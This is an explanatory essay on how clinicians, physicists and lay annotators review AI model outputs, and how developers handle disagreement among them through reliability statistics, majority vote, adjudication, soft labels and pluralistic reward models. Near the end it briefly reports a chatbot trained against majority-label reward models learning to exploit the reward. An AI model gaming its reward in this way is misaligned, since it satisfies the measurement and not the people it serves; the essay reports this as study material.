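OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how clinicians helped the company change ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. OpenAI first mapped the kinds of harm and wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing sensitive conversations and what makes a reply ideal or undesired. Outside mental health and safety experts then reviewed the definitions. OpenAI uses the guides to train the model and to measure it before and after release. Clinicians also wrote ideal responses, rated the safety of responses from different models and advised on the general approach.

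Physicians' comments also become rubrics. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, looking for missing context, overconfidence, unclear next steps and failures to send someone to a doctor. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical answers, drew on 262 doctors with experience in 60 countries. It contains 48,000 criteria, which the model GPT-4.1 applies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

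### The review chain in Project Stagecraft

OpenAI also collects specialist work far outside medicine. According to DigitalToday's summary of an April 2026 Business Insider investigation, the data-labeling company Handshake AI runs Project Stagecraft for OpenAI with about 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers. Their fields range from livestock farming to music composition and flying civil aircraft.

Each freelancer invents a "job persona" based on their own experience and writes a prompt as if asking a colleague to do real work. The prompt covers the goals, the reference material and the finished product. In one example, a nurse specialist asks for a ten-page review of the medical literature on a disease. Under the guidelines, freelancers should describe the job as people really do it and not guess what an AI would need. One contractor put the pay at $50 an hour or more.

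The work then goes through three reviews. Handshake does two, including one in which someone from the relevant industry checks the details of the job, and OpenAI reportedly does the third.

Three reviewers provide only one check on an error that just one of them can recognise. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of the errors they can recognise. A missing attachment, which anyone can spot, gets past all three only 6.4% of the time (0.4³). If the other two reviewers are generalists, only the industry expert can recognise a clinical mistake in the nurse's brief, so it gets through 40% of the time, and adding another generalist would not change that.

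### OpenAI's clinicians and the October 2025 results

OpenAI has built a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them, all psychiatrists, psychologists or primary care practitioners, helped it update ChatGPT's default model. The update, released on October 3, 2025, covered psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms; self-harm and suicide; and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

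OpenAI estimated that only 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that only 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 10,000 messages would therefore give a psychiatrist about five of the first kind and one of the second. OpenAI instead tested its models on conversations chosen because models were likely to handle them badly.

Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and compared the updated GPT-5 with earlier models. OpenAI also ran an automated evaluation on more than 1,000 conversations in each area to measure how often the model complied with the guides.

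| Area | Clinicians: drop in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o | Sample size | Automated compliance score: August GPT-5 → October GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 677 | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 630 | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 507 | 50% → 97% |

For psychosis and mania, the automated evaluation found that failures fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, while the clinicians found a drop of 39%. The clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model, but the automated evaluation compared it with the GPT-5 version of August 15, the baseline that OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) also uses. Because the baselines differ, the gap can't show whether the automated grader passed too many responses. To find out, clinicians would have to judge the August and October versions on the same conversations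 that the grader scored.

The clinicians' result also doesn't show how often the new model still gives undesired responses. OpenAI's announcement reports a 39% drop but not the rate before or after it. The rate could have fallen from 50% to about 31%, or from 10% to about 6%.

Clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If their disagreements are random errors, the true improvement is probably larger than the measured one. Suppose each clinician misjudges 15% of responses at random, so that two of them agree just under 75% of the time. If the true rate of undesired responses falls from 40% to 20%, the clinicians will record a fall from 43% to 29%, which makes a 50% drop look like a 33% drop. But if the clinicians disagree because they have different ideas of good care, the size of the drop depends on which clinicians OpenAI asked.

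### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) examined that second possibility in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. They wrote 90 prompts that varied in how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90, giving 360 responses.

Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going over the rating scales and practising on examples. Each then rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. This produced 1,080 annotations, each with eight scores.

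The ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across factors, and the researchers count anything below 0.40 as poor. With all factors pooled, it was 0.27, and averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised it to 0.53. By the same formula, reaching 0.80 would take an average of ratings from 11 psychiatrists, or from 42 for the least reliable factor, boundaries and disclaimers.

When scoring boundaries, Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Psychiatrist A gave a 4. In interviews afterwards, C explained that a high score required the model to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Both positions are defensible, but averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, a score neither psychiatrist would have given.

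The interviews also showed broader differences. A always asked first whether a response could hurt someone. B worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and not try again. C cared most about cultural context, since advice that suits one community may be wrong for another. B also pointed out that raters have to imagine who is receiving the response, and may imagine different people.

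The three psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, which are among the most dangerous topics. Their scores on these responses lay an average of 0.60 points from their mean on a five-point scale, only slightly more than the 0.46 points on ADHD, where they disagreed least.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or discussion would have resolved these differences, because the psychiatrists understood the rubric and held different views of good care. Their explanation is convincing for boundaries, but a better question might still have helped. All three psychiatrists could probably agree on whether a response states that it comes from an AI. A developer can decide separately and openly whether every response should do so, instead of leaving it implicit in a score.

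The study used a new rubric and only three psychiatrists as raters, all trained in the United States. None of them rated the same response twice, so the study can't measure how consistent each psychiatrist's scores are.

### Why percentage agreement and ICC give different impressions

The two groups of clinicians may have been about equally reliable, even though an agreement rate of 71% to 77% sounds much better than an ICC of 0.27.

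An ICC depends on how much the responses differ in quality as well as how much the raters disagree. Suppose differences between psychiatrists and random error together produce a variance of 0.5 in the scores. If the responses range from dreadful to excellent, with a variance of 1.5, the ICC is 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.5), or 0.75. If every response is fairly good and the variance is only 0.1, the ICC for the same psychiatrists falls to 0.17. If two psychiatrists gave every response either a 4 or a 5, with no relation between their choices, their ICC would be about 0 even though they agreed that every response was acceptable.

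Something like this probably lowered the ICCs for the two harm factors, where C's average scores were 4.73 and 4.78. Scores this close to the top of the scale leave little variation to agree on. The meaning of C's scores is also unclear, because Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every factor but later interpret C's high harm scores as a sign that C found the responses more harmful.

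Percentage agreement includes matches by chance, which kappa corrects for. When clinicians agree on 74% of responses, their kappa is 0.48 if they call half of all responses undesirable, but 0.19 if they call only a fifth undesirable. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the share that its clinicians called undesirable, so readers can't work out which kappa is closer.

Agreement on the boundaries scores is poor by any measure. If a score of 3 or more counts as a pass, rater A passed every response and rater C failed at least 92% of them, so they agreed on at most 8%. A low ICC is a reason to look at the scores themselves, to see whether the raters hold different standards or the responses are just similar.

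### Narrower questions

In HealthBench, physicians judge whether a response meets a single criterion, such as asking for missing information, rather than how good it is overall. HealthBench reports that physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, and about as often with the model that applies the criteria.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. The physicians agreed on 77.5% of the 29,511 cases. The developers probably reported a lower range because their measure gives the less common "not met" verdicts as much weight as the "met" ones. Since 77% of all verdicts were "met", agreement on 77.5% of cases corresponds to a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only about 0.36.

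Physicians' personal strictness accounted for 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, but strictness made a large difference among Jafari's psychiatrists. A yes-or-no criterion may leave less room for a personal standard, though the two studies also differ in their subject matter and in how they chose raters.

Borgohain and Mariathas traced much of the disagreement they could explain to missing information. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation was ambiguous or left out something important, compared with 13.4% of cases in which the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% of cases without any uncertainty. The antidepressant question leaves out the drug and the dose, so doctors might disagree because they assume different ones. Adding those details to the test case could help, but this approach wouldn't work everywhere, because these categories explained only about 3%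 of the variation in disagreement. Most cases also had just two physicians, so a split was usually one against one.

Psychiatrists can agree well when the question is narrow enough. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) introduces Safe-Psych, a test built from 1,048 anonymised notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital. Two psychiatrists independently decided whether each note contained enough information for a diagnosis, and they agreed on 90.4%. When both judged a note sufficient, they agreed 94.1% of the time on which section first made a diagnosis possible. They chose the same diagnosis in 79.9% of those cases, and one from the same broad group, such as mood disorders, in 89.5%. A senior psychiatrist settled disagreements about the diagnosis and whether the note was sufficient.

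Even the 90.4% agreement rate needs careful interpretation, because the psychiatrists agreed much less often about which notes were insufficient. Both called 81% of the notes sufficient and 9% insufficient, and they split on the remaining 10%. When one psychiatrist found a note insufficient, the other agreed only about half the time. Cohen's kappa for the same judgments is 0.59, while Gwet's AC1 is 0.87, because most notes were clearly sufficient. A chatbot developer would care most about the notes that at least one psychiatrist found insufficient, because in those cases the model should ask a question instead of answering.

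### What lay raters miss

Specialists who disagree with one another can still notice things that other people overlook. Chi and colleagues gave lay raters a simplified version of the rubric that two clinically trained annotators used, and the lay raters caught only 60% of the endorsements that both annotators had marked. The lay raters had been told to look for endorsement, so a lack of instruction alone doesn't explain why they missed the rest.

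The lay raters made the opposite mistake with comfort, reporting it in 41% of the cases where both experts saw none. The equivalent figure for endorsement was only 14%. They also found 86% of the comforting behaviours that both experts had marked. A reward model trained on their ratings would credit warm responses for comfort they did not offer, and would often fail to penalise them for telling a user that their version of a quarrel was right.

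The evidence is thin, however. The 60% represents 18 of 30 instances, and the true figure could plausibly be between 42% and 75%. The two experts came from a university counseling program, and their agreement on endorsement was modest, with a kappa of 0.40, compared with 0.80 on comfort. The kappa for endorsement between the averaged lay ratings and the averaged expert ratings was 0.41. This suggests that lay raters as a group pick up some of what experts do, but because averaging removes some of the noise, it doesn't show that lay raters are as good as experts.

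### Narrow specialties and the choice of experts

A specialist's expertise is narrower than their job title suggests. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, recruited faculty and graduate researchers, mostly from Yale, to check physics tests, and matched each problem to someone in its subfield. For CritPt, a collection of research-level problems, they could cover only 56 of the 70 because they lacked people and expertise for the rest. A company checking a question about psychiatric drugs in pregnancy has a similar problem, since a general pharmacist and an obstetrician may both know too little.

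Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agreed more when judging cases in their own specialty. But they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that the physician had handled, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

Expert coverage is also thin within each country. Nearly 300 clinicians with experience in 60 countries average about five per country, and those five have to cover psychiatry, psychology and general medicine. Crisis services, drug names and prescribing rules differ between countries, so a reply that an American psychiatrist approves may give a user in another country a phone number that doesn't work. Some developers now adapt medical AI benchmarks for individual countries. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a version of HealthBench for Japan, relies on clinicians to review the adapted material. Even with local knowledge, two physicians who judged 911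 of its items disagreed on some of them (kappa = 0.51).

The developer also chooses the experts. OpenAI calls the clinicians who graded its October update independent, but it assembled the network itself and decided which results to publish. It can also overrule its experts, as it did in April 2025 when it released a GPT-4o update despite some expert testers' doubts.

This can affect the results even if everyone acts honestly. Jafari and colleagues note that their psychiatrists' ratings depended partly on their prior views about whether AI should offer mental health support. A clinician who thinks it shouldn't is presumably less likely to join a chatbot company's network. Psychiatrist A's average score on boundaries was 3.8, and psychiatrist C's was 2.1. A panel of psychiatrists like A would have approved nearly everything that a panel of psychiatrists like C rejected, even though the ratings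 within each panel would have looked reassuringly consistent.

### Errors in answers that experts wrote

Even in mathematics and science, where answers are right or wrong, experts make mistakes when writing the answer key, the list of answers that graders treat as correct.

Ansari and colleagues checked six physics tests, including the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which specialists wrote. In that exam, they looked at 98 physics questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. They found that 86 were faulty, for example because the reference answer was wrong or the question omitted an assumption needed to solve it. Removing these 86 questions from the set of 202 raised the model's score from 47.3% to 78.7%.

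The auditors repaired questions in two other tests that specialists had written. In CMT-Benchmark, on condensed matter physics, 29 of the 50 questions needed repair and one could not be repaired. The model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. In CritPt, it rose from 32.3% to 87.5%, but flawed questions explain little of that increase, because the model already scored 82.6% on the original wording once the auditors had worked out their own reference answers and used a different grading procedure.

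The audit of Humanity's Last Exam was itself biased, because the physicists examined only questions the model had failed. They could therefore find errors that had lowered its score but not errors that had raised it. They also read the model's responses, and persuasive derivations may have swayed some of them. Even so, they found flaws in 86 of the 202 questions. That 43% is a minimum, because the questions the model got right may contain more errors.

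*From Small to Large* (2026) describes a similar check of medical questions that used AI in place of experts. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the answer keys of 612 questions, most of which either had divided the leading models or had been missed by every model. It chose its own answer before assessing the official one. A second AI reviewer, instructed to defend the official answer, re-examined the 136 objections, and 125 survived. Removing those 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points but hardly changed the ranking. The two reviewers may share blind spots, so the 125 are better treated as a list for a doctor to check than as confirmed errors.

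Errors like these would do more damage in training than in a test, where the model loses a point for each wrong key. When a model is trained on checkable answers, a wrong key means it loses reward each time it solves the problem correctly and gains reward if it happens to reproduce the expert's mistake. Developers can find many of these errors cheaply by sending an expert the questions on which several strong models agree with one another but not with the key.

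### When the model outperforms its reviewers

The physicists could still tell who was right, given enough time. Checking becomes harder when a model regularly outperforms its reviewers. In HealthBench's early tests, doctors could improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the doctors.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports a wider gap on a newer test, HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.4, which later models have surpassed, scored 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT built for clinicians and 48.1 without it. Answers written by physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7. OpenAI designed the test, deliberately including many difficult conversations, and ran it on its own models.

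Doctors can judge answers well even when they write worse ones than the model, because judging is easier than writing. Doctors also wrote the criteria for these scores. A rubric combines what several doctors would look for, while a doctor answering alone may forget an item or think it too obvious to mention. The result shows that the model met doctors' written standards more fully than individual doctors did.

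Models can now also apply those standards about as consistently as doctors. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared Gemma-4-31B, a fairly small open model, with HealthBench's physicians. The model's agreement with the physicians' verdicts was 0.698, where 1 is a perfect match, and the physicians' agreement with one another was 0.672. It therefore seems hard to justify paying a doctor to decide whether a response meets a clearly written criterion, except as a check on the model. The case for experts is stronger when nobody has managed to write the criteria down, as with the research proposals in the *TASTE* study, which experts still judged better than the models did.

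Experts also have to find mistakes that have become very rare. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations from their daily work and rated all but about 28 of the responses (99.6%) safe and accurate. At that rate, a doctor who misjudges 2% of responses, good or bad, will flag about five good ones for every bad one. A developer who notices that most of her objections are mistaken may start to ignore them. The bad responses she misses are harder to notice. If the doctors in that trial missed half of the bad responses, the true number was about 56, but the published figure would still be 99.6%.

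## What to do when reviewers disagree

Suppose a developer asks ten reviewers to compare two cautious answers to the antidepressant question. Answer B tells the user to plan the reduction with whoever prescribed the drug. Answer C gives the same advice and adds a general description of how doctors usually lower the dose. Seven reviewers choose B and three choose C. The developer can record B as the winner, record the seven-to-three split, or ask somebody else to decide. The best choice depends on why the reviewers disagreed.

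### Four causes of disagreement

| Cause | Example | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | A reviewer clicks on the wrong answer | The reviewer chooses differently when the pair comes up again | Correct or discard the label; improve training or the rating screen |
| An unclear instruction | The guidelines ask for helpfulness and for caution about medicines, but don't rank them | Reviewers stand by their choices but cite different rules, or read one rule differently | Rewrite the guideline and relabel the cases it covers |
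| Missing information | Reviewers assume different drugs, or don't know how tapering works | Their reasons rest on different assumptions, and some change their minds when they learn the facts | Add the facts, ask someone who knows them, or favour answers that ask the user |
| A real difference of approach or values | One pharmacist wants users to be well informed, while another fears they will act alone | The choices survive repetition, clear rules and shared facts | Decide whose view should count, and record the split |

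Asking reviewers to judge a case twice is the simplest way to find careless mistakes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats each label as a measurement whose error can come from the case, the annotator or the circumstances at the time. In its illustration, an annotator rejects a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures both times because they lack medical knowledge. The same annotator first accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then rejects it, perhaps because they are tired. If the annotator had labelled each claim only once, a reviewer could not distinguish the two kinds of mistake from the labels.

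A reviewer who makes the same choice twice probably didn't make a careless mistake, but could still be wrong or have a different opinion. The developer then has to ask whether some fact would settle the question. A fact could settle whether C describes tapering correctly, but probably not whether a chatbot should describe tapering at all.

Some errors can be found without repeating the annotation. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out logically inconsistent labels but keeps those that differ only in degree. If two annotators both prefer the first response, and one rates the pair good and normal while the other rates it good and bad, both labels stay. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) makes a similar distinction for scales. A label one step from the right one usually reflects an unclear boundary between categories, while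 a label several steps away damages the data much more.

Collecting more votes also helps distinguish mistakes from real disagreement. If every attentive reviewer would choose B but each slips 10% of the time, the split will settle near 90–10, so a split that stays near 70–30 after fifty votes needs another explanation. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which raters judged whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings, so noise alone couldn't explain it.

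In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two public datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Annotators clearly diverged on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Response length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% and 44% of the disagreements. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, ambiguous requests to 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses to 14% and 24%. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes.

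That conclusion goes a little further than the data. All ten of their categories describe the request or the responses, and none covers annotator error. If an annotator clicked carelessly on a pair of responses of unequal length, the result could therefore be counted as a disagreement about length. When three of the researchers classified the same examples, their kappa was just under 0.6, so they often disagreed about why the annotators had differed. Ghafouri and colleagues' finding that many annotators contradict their own earlier scores also suggests that some of these splits did not reflect settled preferences.

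### Three roles for annotators

Knowing the cause doesn't tell the developer whose view should win. Coyne argues that this depends on the annotators' role. Besides extending the designers' judgment or giving evidence, annotators can hold authority as representatives of the public. Their decision then gives the company a reason to act even if it thinks they are mistaken. Evidence can concern facts or, as in a poll, what a community thinks. The dispute between B and C would go differently under each role:

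| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | May the company overrule them? | What to do with the 7–3 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who tend to answer as the designers would | Which answer fits company policy? | Yes, freely | Record B and treat the three votes as noise |
| Give evidence about facts | Pharmacists and doctors | Is C's description accurate and safe? | Only for good reason, such as better evidence | Usually record the majority view |
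| Give evidence about public attitudes | A representative sample | Would most people want this description? | Only if the sample or the question was poor | Keep 70–30, since the split is the finding |
| Decide as representatives | A random, representative group | Should the chatbot give this description? | No, within limits agreed beforehand | Majority rule by default, perhaps with extra weight for minorities |

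Coyne would settle disagreements about medication dosage by factual evidence, those about tone mostly by the designers' judgment, those about offensiveness by community standards, and those about political controversy through representatives. The dispute between B and C involves several of these questions. Pharmacists can say whether C is accurate, but their training gives them no special right to decide how much medical information a chatbot should volunteer.

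Developers can also undermine a role by the way they run the project. For InstructGPT, OpenAI tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. This makes sense if annotators extend the researchers' judgment, but it would defeat the purpose of a representative group by removing people whose views the company wanted to learn. Coyne also suggests that vague instructions explain some of the low agreement in published datasets. An annotator told to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" doesn't know whether to apply the company's standard, the public's or their own.

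One objection is that annotators can't hold real authority over a company that hires and instructs them. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies to supervise their own conduct, and that a company could likewise set up a panel and then not interfere with it. This works only if the company binds itself in advance, and Coyne concedes that such consent is seldom explicit. Coyne's examples of this role are research proposals. In one of them, jury learning, Gordon and colleagues model every annotator in a dataset, but the developer still chooses which groups make up the "jury" and in what proportions.

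### Majority vote

Majority vote works well for factual questions when reviewers are independent. If three reviewers are each right 75% of the time, all three are right in 42% of cases and exactly two in another 42%, so the majority is right 84% of the time. With five such reviewers, the majority is right 90% of the time. Coyne uses this reasoning, which goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem, to justify a single winning label for objective facts.

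Taking the majority vote of three reviewers helps less when they make the same mistakes. If each is right 75% of the time and they always err together, the majority is also right only 75% of the time. If they err together on half of the cases and independently on the other half, the majority is right about 80% of the time.

Majority vote also records a 7–3 split and a 10–0 split as the same label, and it doesn't show whether the losing response was bad or merely second best. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Malaysia, where even the year of independence can be 1957 or 1963, depending on whether one means Malaya or the larger federation. Twenty participants judged answers to 107 questions on topics such as religion, language and work. Each question had three answers and three judges, who could accept any number of answers. On 79% of questions, at least two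 judges accepted more than one answer. A majority accepted the answer in one of the three positions on 73 questions, but that answer won, outright or on a tie-break, on only 14.

The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of questions would still have had two or more answers that a majority accepted. Their written reasons suggest that they accepted at least some answers deliberately, but the count alone isn't enough to distinguish shared approval from leniency. The study shows more convincingly that a forced choice always produces a winner, even when the judges would have been content with either answer.

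### Estimating each reviewer's reliability

A majority vote counts careful and careless reviewers equally. Dawid and Skene proposed an alternative in 1979, which estimates the reviewers' error rates and the true labels by turns. For safety labels, it works like this:

1. Take the majority vote on each response as a provisional answer.
2. For each reviewer, estimate how often they catch an unsafe response and how often they flag a safe one.
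3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each response is unsafe.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose that 10% of responses are unsafe. Two reviewers each catch half of them and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones. A third catches 90% and wrongly flags 2%. The third reviewer flags a response, and the other two pass it. The weights for the two possibilities are

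unsafe: 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.0225

safe: 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.0162

The response is therefore unsafe with probability 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.0162), or 58%, although two of the three reviewers voted that it was safe. Later versions also estimate how hard each case is. Chew and colleagues mention one called GLAD, in which an error on a hard case is weaker evidence of an unreliable reviewer than an error on an easy one.

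The method needs reviewers who have judged many of the same cases, and it can go badly wrong when they share a mistake. Suppose three lay reviewers and a pharmacist judge 100 pairs about medicines. The lay reviewers all make the same error on 30 pairs and are right on the rest, while the pharmacist is always right. Measured against the provisional answers, the lay reviewers look perfect and the pharmacist has an error rate of 30%, so the next round gives her judgments less weight. Gold items, whose answers a specialist has verified, can correct this if some of them cover the shared mistake.

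Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that every case has one true label, so it cannot distinguish a reviewer with unusual but consistent values from one who is bad at the job. Chew and colleagues propose a check for whether a task behaves as if it has a single truth or several, which a developer could run before choosing a method.

### Adjudication and consensus meetings

In adjudication, another person or a panel decides the cases on which the first reviewers disagree. This saves money because the adjudicator sees only those cases. If two independent reviewers are each right 75% of the time on a two-way choice, they agree on the right answer in 56% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 6%, and disagree in 38%. An adjudicator who is also right 75% of the time brings the share of correct final answers to 84%. A majority vote of three such reviewers is equally accurate, but it needs a third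 judgment on every case instead of 38% of them. A specialist adjudicator who is right 95% of the time brings the share to 92%.

In the second case, the first two reviewers had agreed on about three-quarters of the remaining errors, so the specialist never saw them. An even better specialist would hardly help, and the money would be better spent checking a random sample of items on which reviewers agreed.

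Adjudication suits factual disputes and disputes over unclear rules, where the adjudicator can also fix the guideline. It does little to resolve a conflict of values. If a fourth psychiatrist had settled the scores on boundaries in Jafari and colleagues' study, the result would have depended on whether that person thought more like psychiatrist A or psychiatrist C.

The alternative is to let the reviewers talk. Discussion can quickly clear up a slip or supply a fact that one reviewer lacked. If a reviewer points out that the user never named her drug, a colleague who had assumed a particular one may change their mind. But people also give way because a colleague is more senior, more confident or more stubborn. If the more forceful of the same two reviewers always wins the argument but is no more accurate than the other, the pair will be right 75% of the time, the same as one person working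 alone, while their recorded agreement rises from 62% to 100%.

Agreement after a meeting is poor evidence of accuracy. In the *TASTE* study, experts agreed more after discussing their scores, but the researchers had also dropped the less clear pairs, so the rise doesn't show how much the discussion helped. Developers should save each reviewer's vote from before the meeting and note what changed their mind. Noticing a missing dose is a better reason to change a vote than going along with the group.

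### Soft labels

A soft label records how the votes were split. For the 7–3 vote, the target is a 70% probability that a person prefers B, and the reward gap that fits it is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85. If the reward model produces a gap of 3, it gives B a probability of 95%. Its penalty is then 0.05 if the label records only that B won, but 0.95 if the label is soft. With the winner-only label, the penalty keeps falling as the gap grows, whereas with the soft label it rises once the gap exceeds 0.85. Training on all ten votes as separate comparisons has the same effect as using the soft label.

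Keeping every rating can change the trained model considerably. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of responses to gender-related prompts from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. It compared five ways of preparing the toxicity ratings: keeping them all, taking the majority, using only unanimous cases, taking one person's rating, and averaging. Models trained on all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than models trained on majority votes.

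Disagreement may not be the whole explanation. The full set held 5,475 ratings of 1,761 responses, so models trained on all of them had roughly three times as many records as they would with one label per response. Raters differed on 85% of responses, but on the five-point scale used, even a 4 and a 5 counted as a difference.

Soft labels are imprecise when each pair has few votes. Even ten votes give only a rough idea of the wider split, since a 7–3 result is compatible with anything from about 40% to 89% of people preferring B. A reward model can pool evidence from many similar pairs, but most datasets have three or four votes per pair, or just one. Soft labels also don't show whether a small gap reflects indifference or strong disagreement. A 50–50 split gives a gap of 0 both when everybody finds two responses equally good and when half the reviewers love the response that the other half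 find offensive.

Zhang and colleagues found that training a reward model on all votes instead of the majority made it less decisive, including on pairs where people agreed. They also tested whether the size of the gap between a model's scores for two responses could separate divisive pairs from agreed ones. On a scale where guessing scores 50%, the models scored 44% to 49%, whichever labels they were trained on.

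### Reward models that represent spread

Zhang and colleagues built a reward model that gives each response an average reward and a spread. The spread is small when everybody finds a response decent and large when the response divides people. The model scored 58% to 62% at separating divisive pairs of responses from agreed ones, and another version, which predicts how many people would give each score from 1 to 5, reached 65%. The first model was as accurate as an ordinary reward model at predicting which response people would choose. Both versions are still weak at detecting disagreement, so a developer could use them to pick cases for a closer look but not to settle those cases.

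Comparisons alone can't determine the spread, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove. Their model gives the probability that a person prefers B to C as

P(B preferred to C) = Φ((*r*B − *r*C) / √(*s*B² + *s*C²))

where *r* is a response's average reward, *s* its spread, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. A reward gap of 0.74 with both spreads equal to 1 gives 70%. A gap of 7.4 with both spreads equal to 10 also gives 70%, so no number of votes could distinguish the two. Zhang and colleagues' model gets a scale from annotators' reports of how strongly they preferred a response. Fang and colleagues get one from two "anchors", labels that record whether each response clears a low bar and a high one.

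The chances that a response clears the low bar and the high bar are enough to work out its average and spread. If the low bar is at 0 and the high bar is at 1, a response with a 69% chance of clearing the low bar and a 31% chance of clearing the high one has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 1. With chances of 84% and 16%, the average is still 0.5, but the spread is only 0.5.

On one dataset, the reward models with anchors scored 78% to 82% on RewardBench, compared with 72% for an ordinary model with soft labels and 76% for one with majority labels. But on a second benchmark, the ordinary soft-label model scored 59.3% and beat both versions whose anchors came from a language model. The anchors came from a strong existing reward model or from DeepSeek models, so part of the gain may come from the quality judgments built into those models and have little to do with human disagreement.

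The researchers also trained a chatbot against each reward model and scored its final answers with a separate, larger reward model rather than human judges. With majority labels, the answers quickly got worse as the chatbot learned to exploit the reward. They also got worse quickly with the model that had a spread but no anchors. The anchored versions stayed stable, and the plain soft-label model didn't show the same rapid decline. Soft labels are therefore an easy improvement over majority labels for a developer who already has several votes per pair.

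### Several reward models

A spread shows that people differ but not what each side wants. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a small set of reward models, each with its own consistent preferences. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of models that score one response higher equals the share of people who prefer it. For the 7–3 vote, models with 70% of the weight should score B higher.

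The error is the squared difference between the two shares. A single reward model must rank one response above the other, so its share is 0 or 100%, and its error on this pair is at least (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. With three equally weighted models, two of which rank B higher, the error is about 0.001. The same few models have to match thousands of pairs at once, which is harder than matching one.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models needed depends on the desired accuracy, not on the number of annotators. Polling works for a similar reason. If each model copied one randomly chosen person, the expected squared error with *k* models would be at most 1/(4*k*), so with 25 models it would be at most 0.01 for a population of any size.

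In practice, the researchers add one model at a time and train each on the errors the existing set still makes. On four datasets, two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single model, and the gains tapered off at around six. This was a fairly easy test, because the measure considers only which response scores higher. An ordinary reward model with soft labels could predict the 70% correctly through the size of the gap between its scores, but the measure ignores that gap. The researchers defend the measure by arguing that the ranking of responses largely determines what the trained chatbot does. One of the four datasets used scores from AI models in place of human annotators.

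The method doesn't use annotators' identities, so it can't recover real groups of people. Suppose 30% of reviewers dissent on tapering and 30% dissent on tone. The two sets of dissenters might be the same people or largely different ones, and the vote shares would be identical in both cases.

### Objections to keeping disagreement

A chatbot still has to give the user an answer. Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to get one from several models: show a range of answers or merge them into one, let the user's stated preferences pick the model, or choose a model at random in proportion to its weight. Random choice may suit story writing, but for the antidepressant question, 30% of users would get the general description and 70% wouldn't, for no reason anyone could explain to them.

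Knowing the spread of rewards also makes it possible to prefer answers that hardly anyone finds bad. Suppose one answer has an average reward of 1.0 and a spread of 1.0, and another has an average of 0.8 and a spread of 0.2. At the tenth percentile, the first scores −0.28 and the second 0.54, so the second ranks higher despite its lower average. Fang and colleagues found that choosing answers by such low percentiles gave better results in their tests. The objection that somebody must decide is correct, but the decision can take the disagreement into account.

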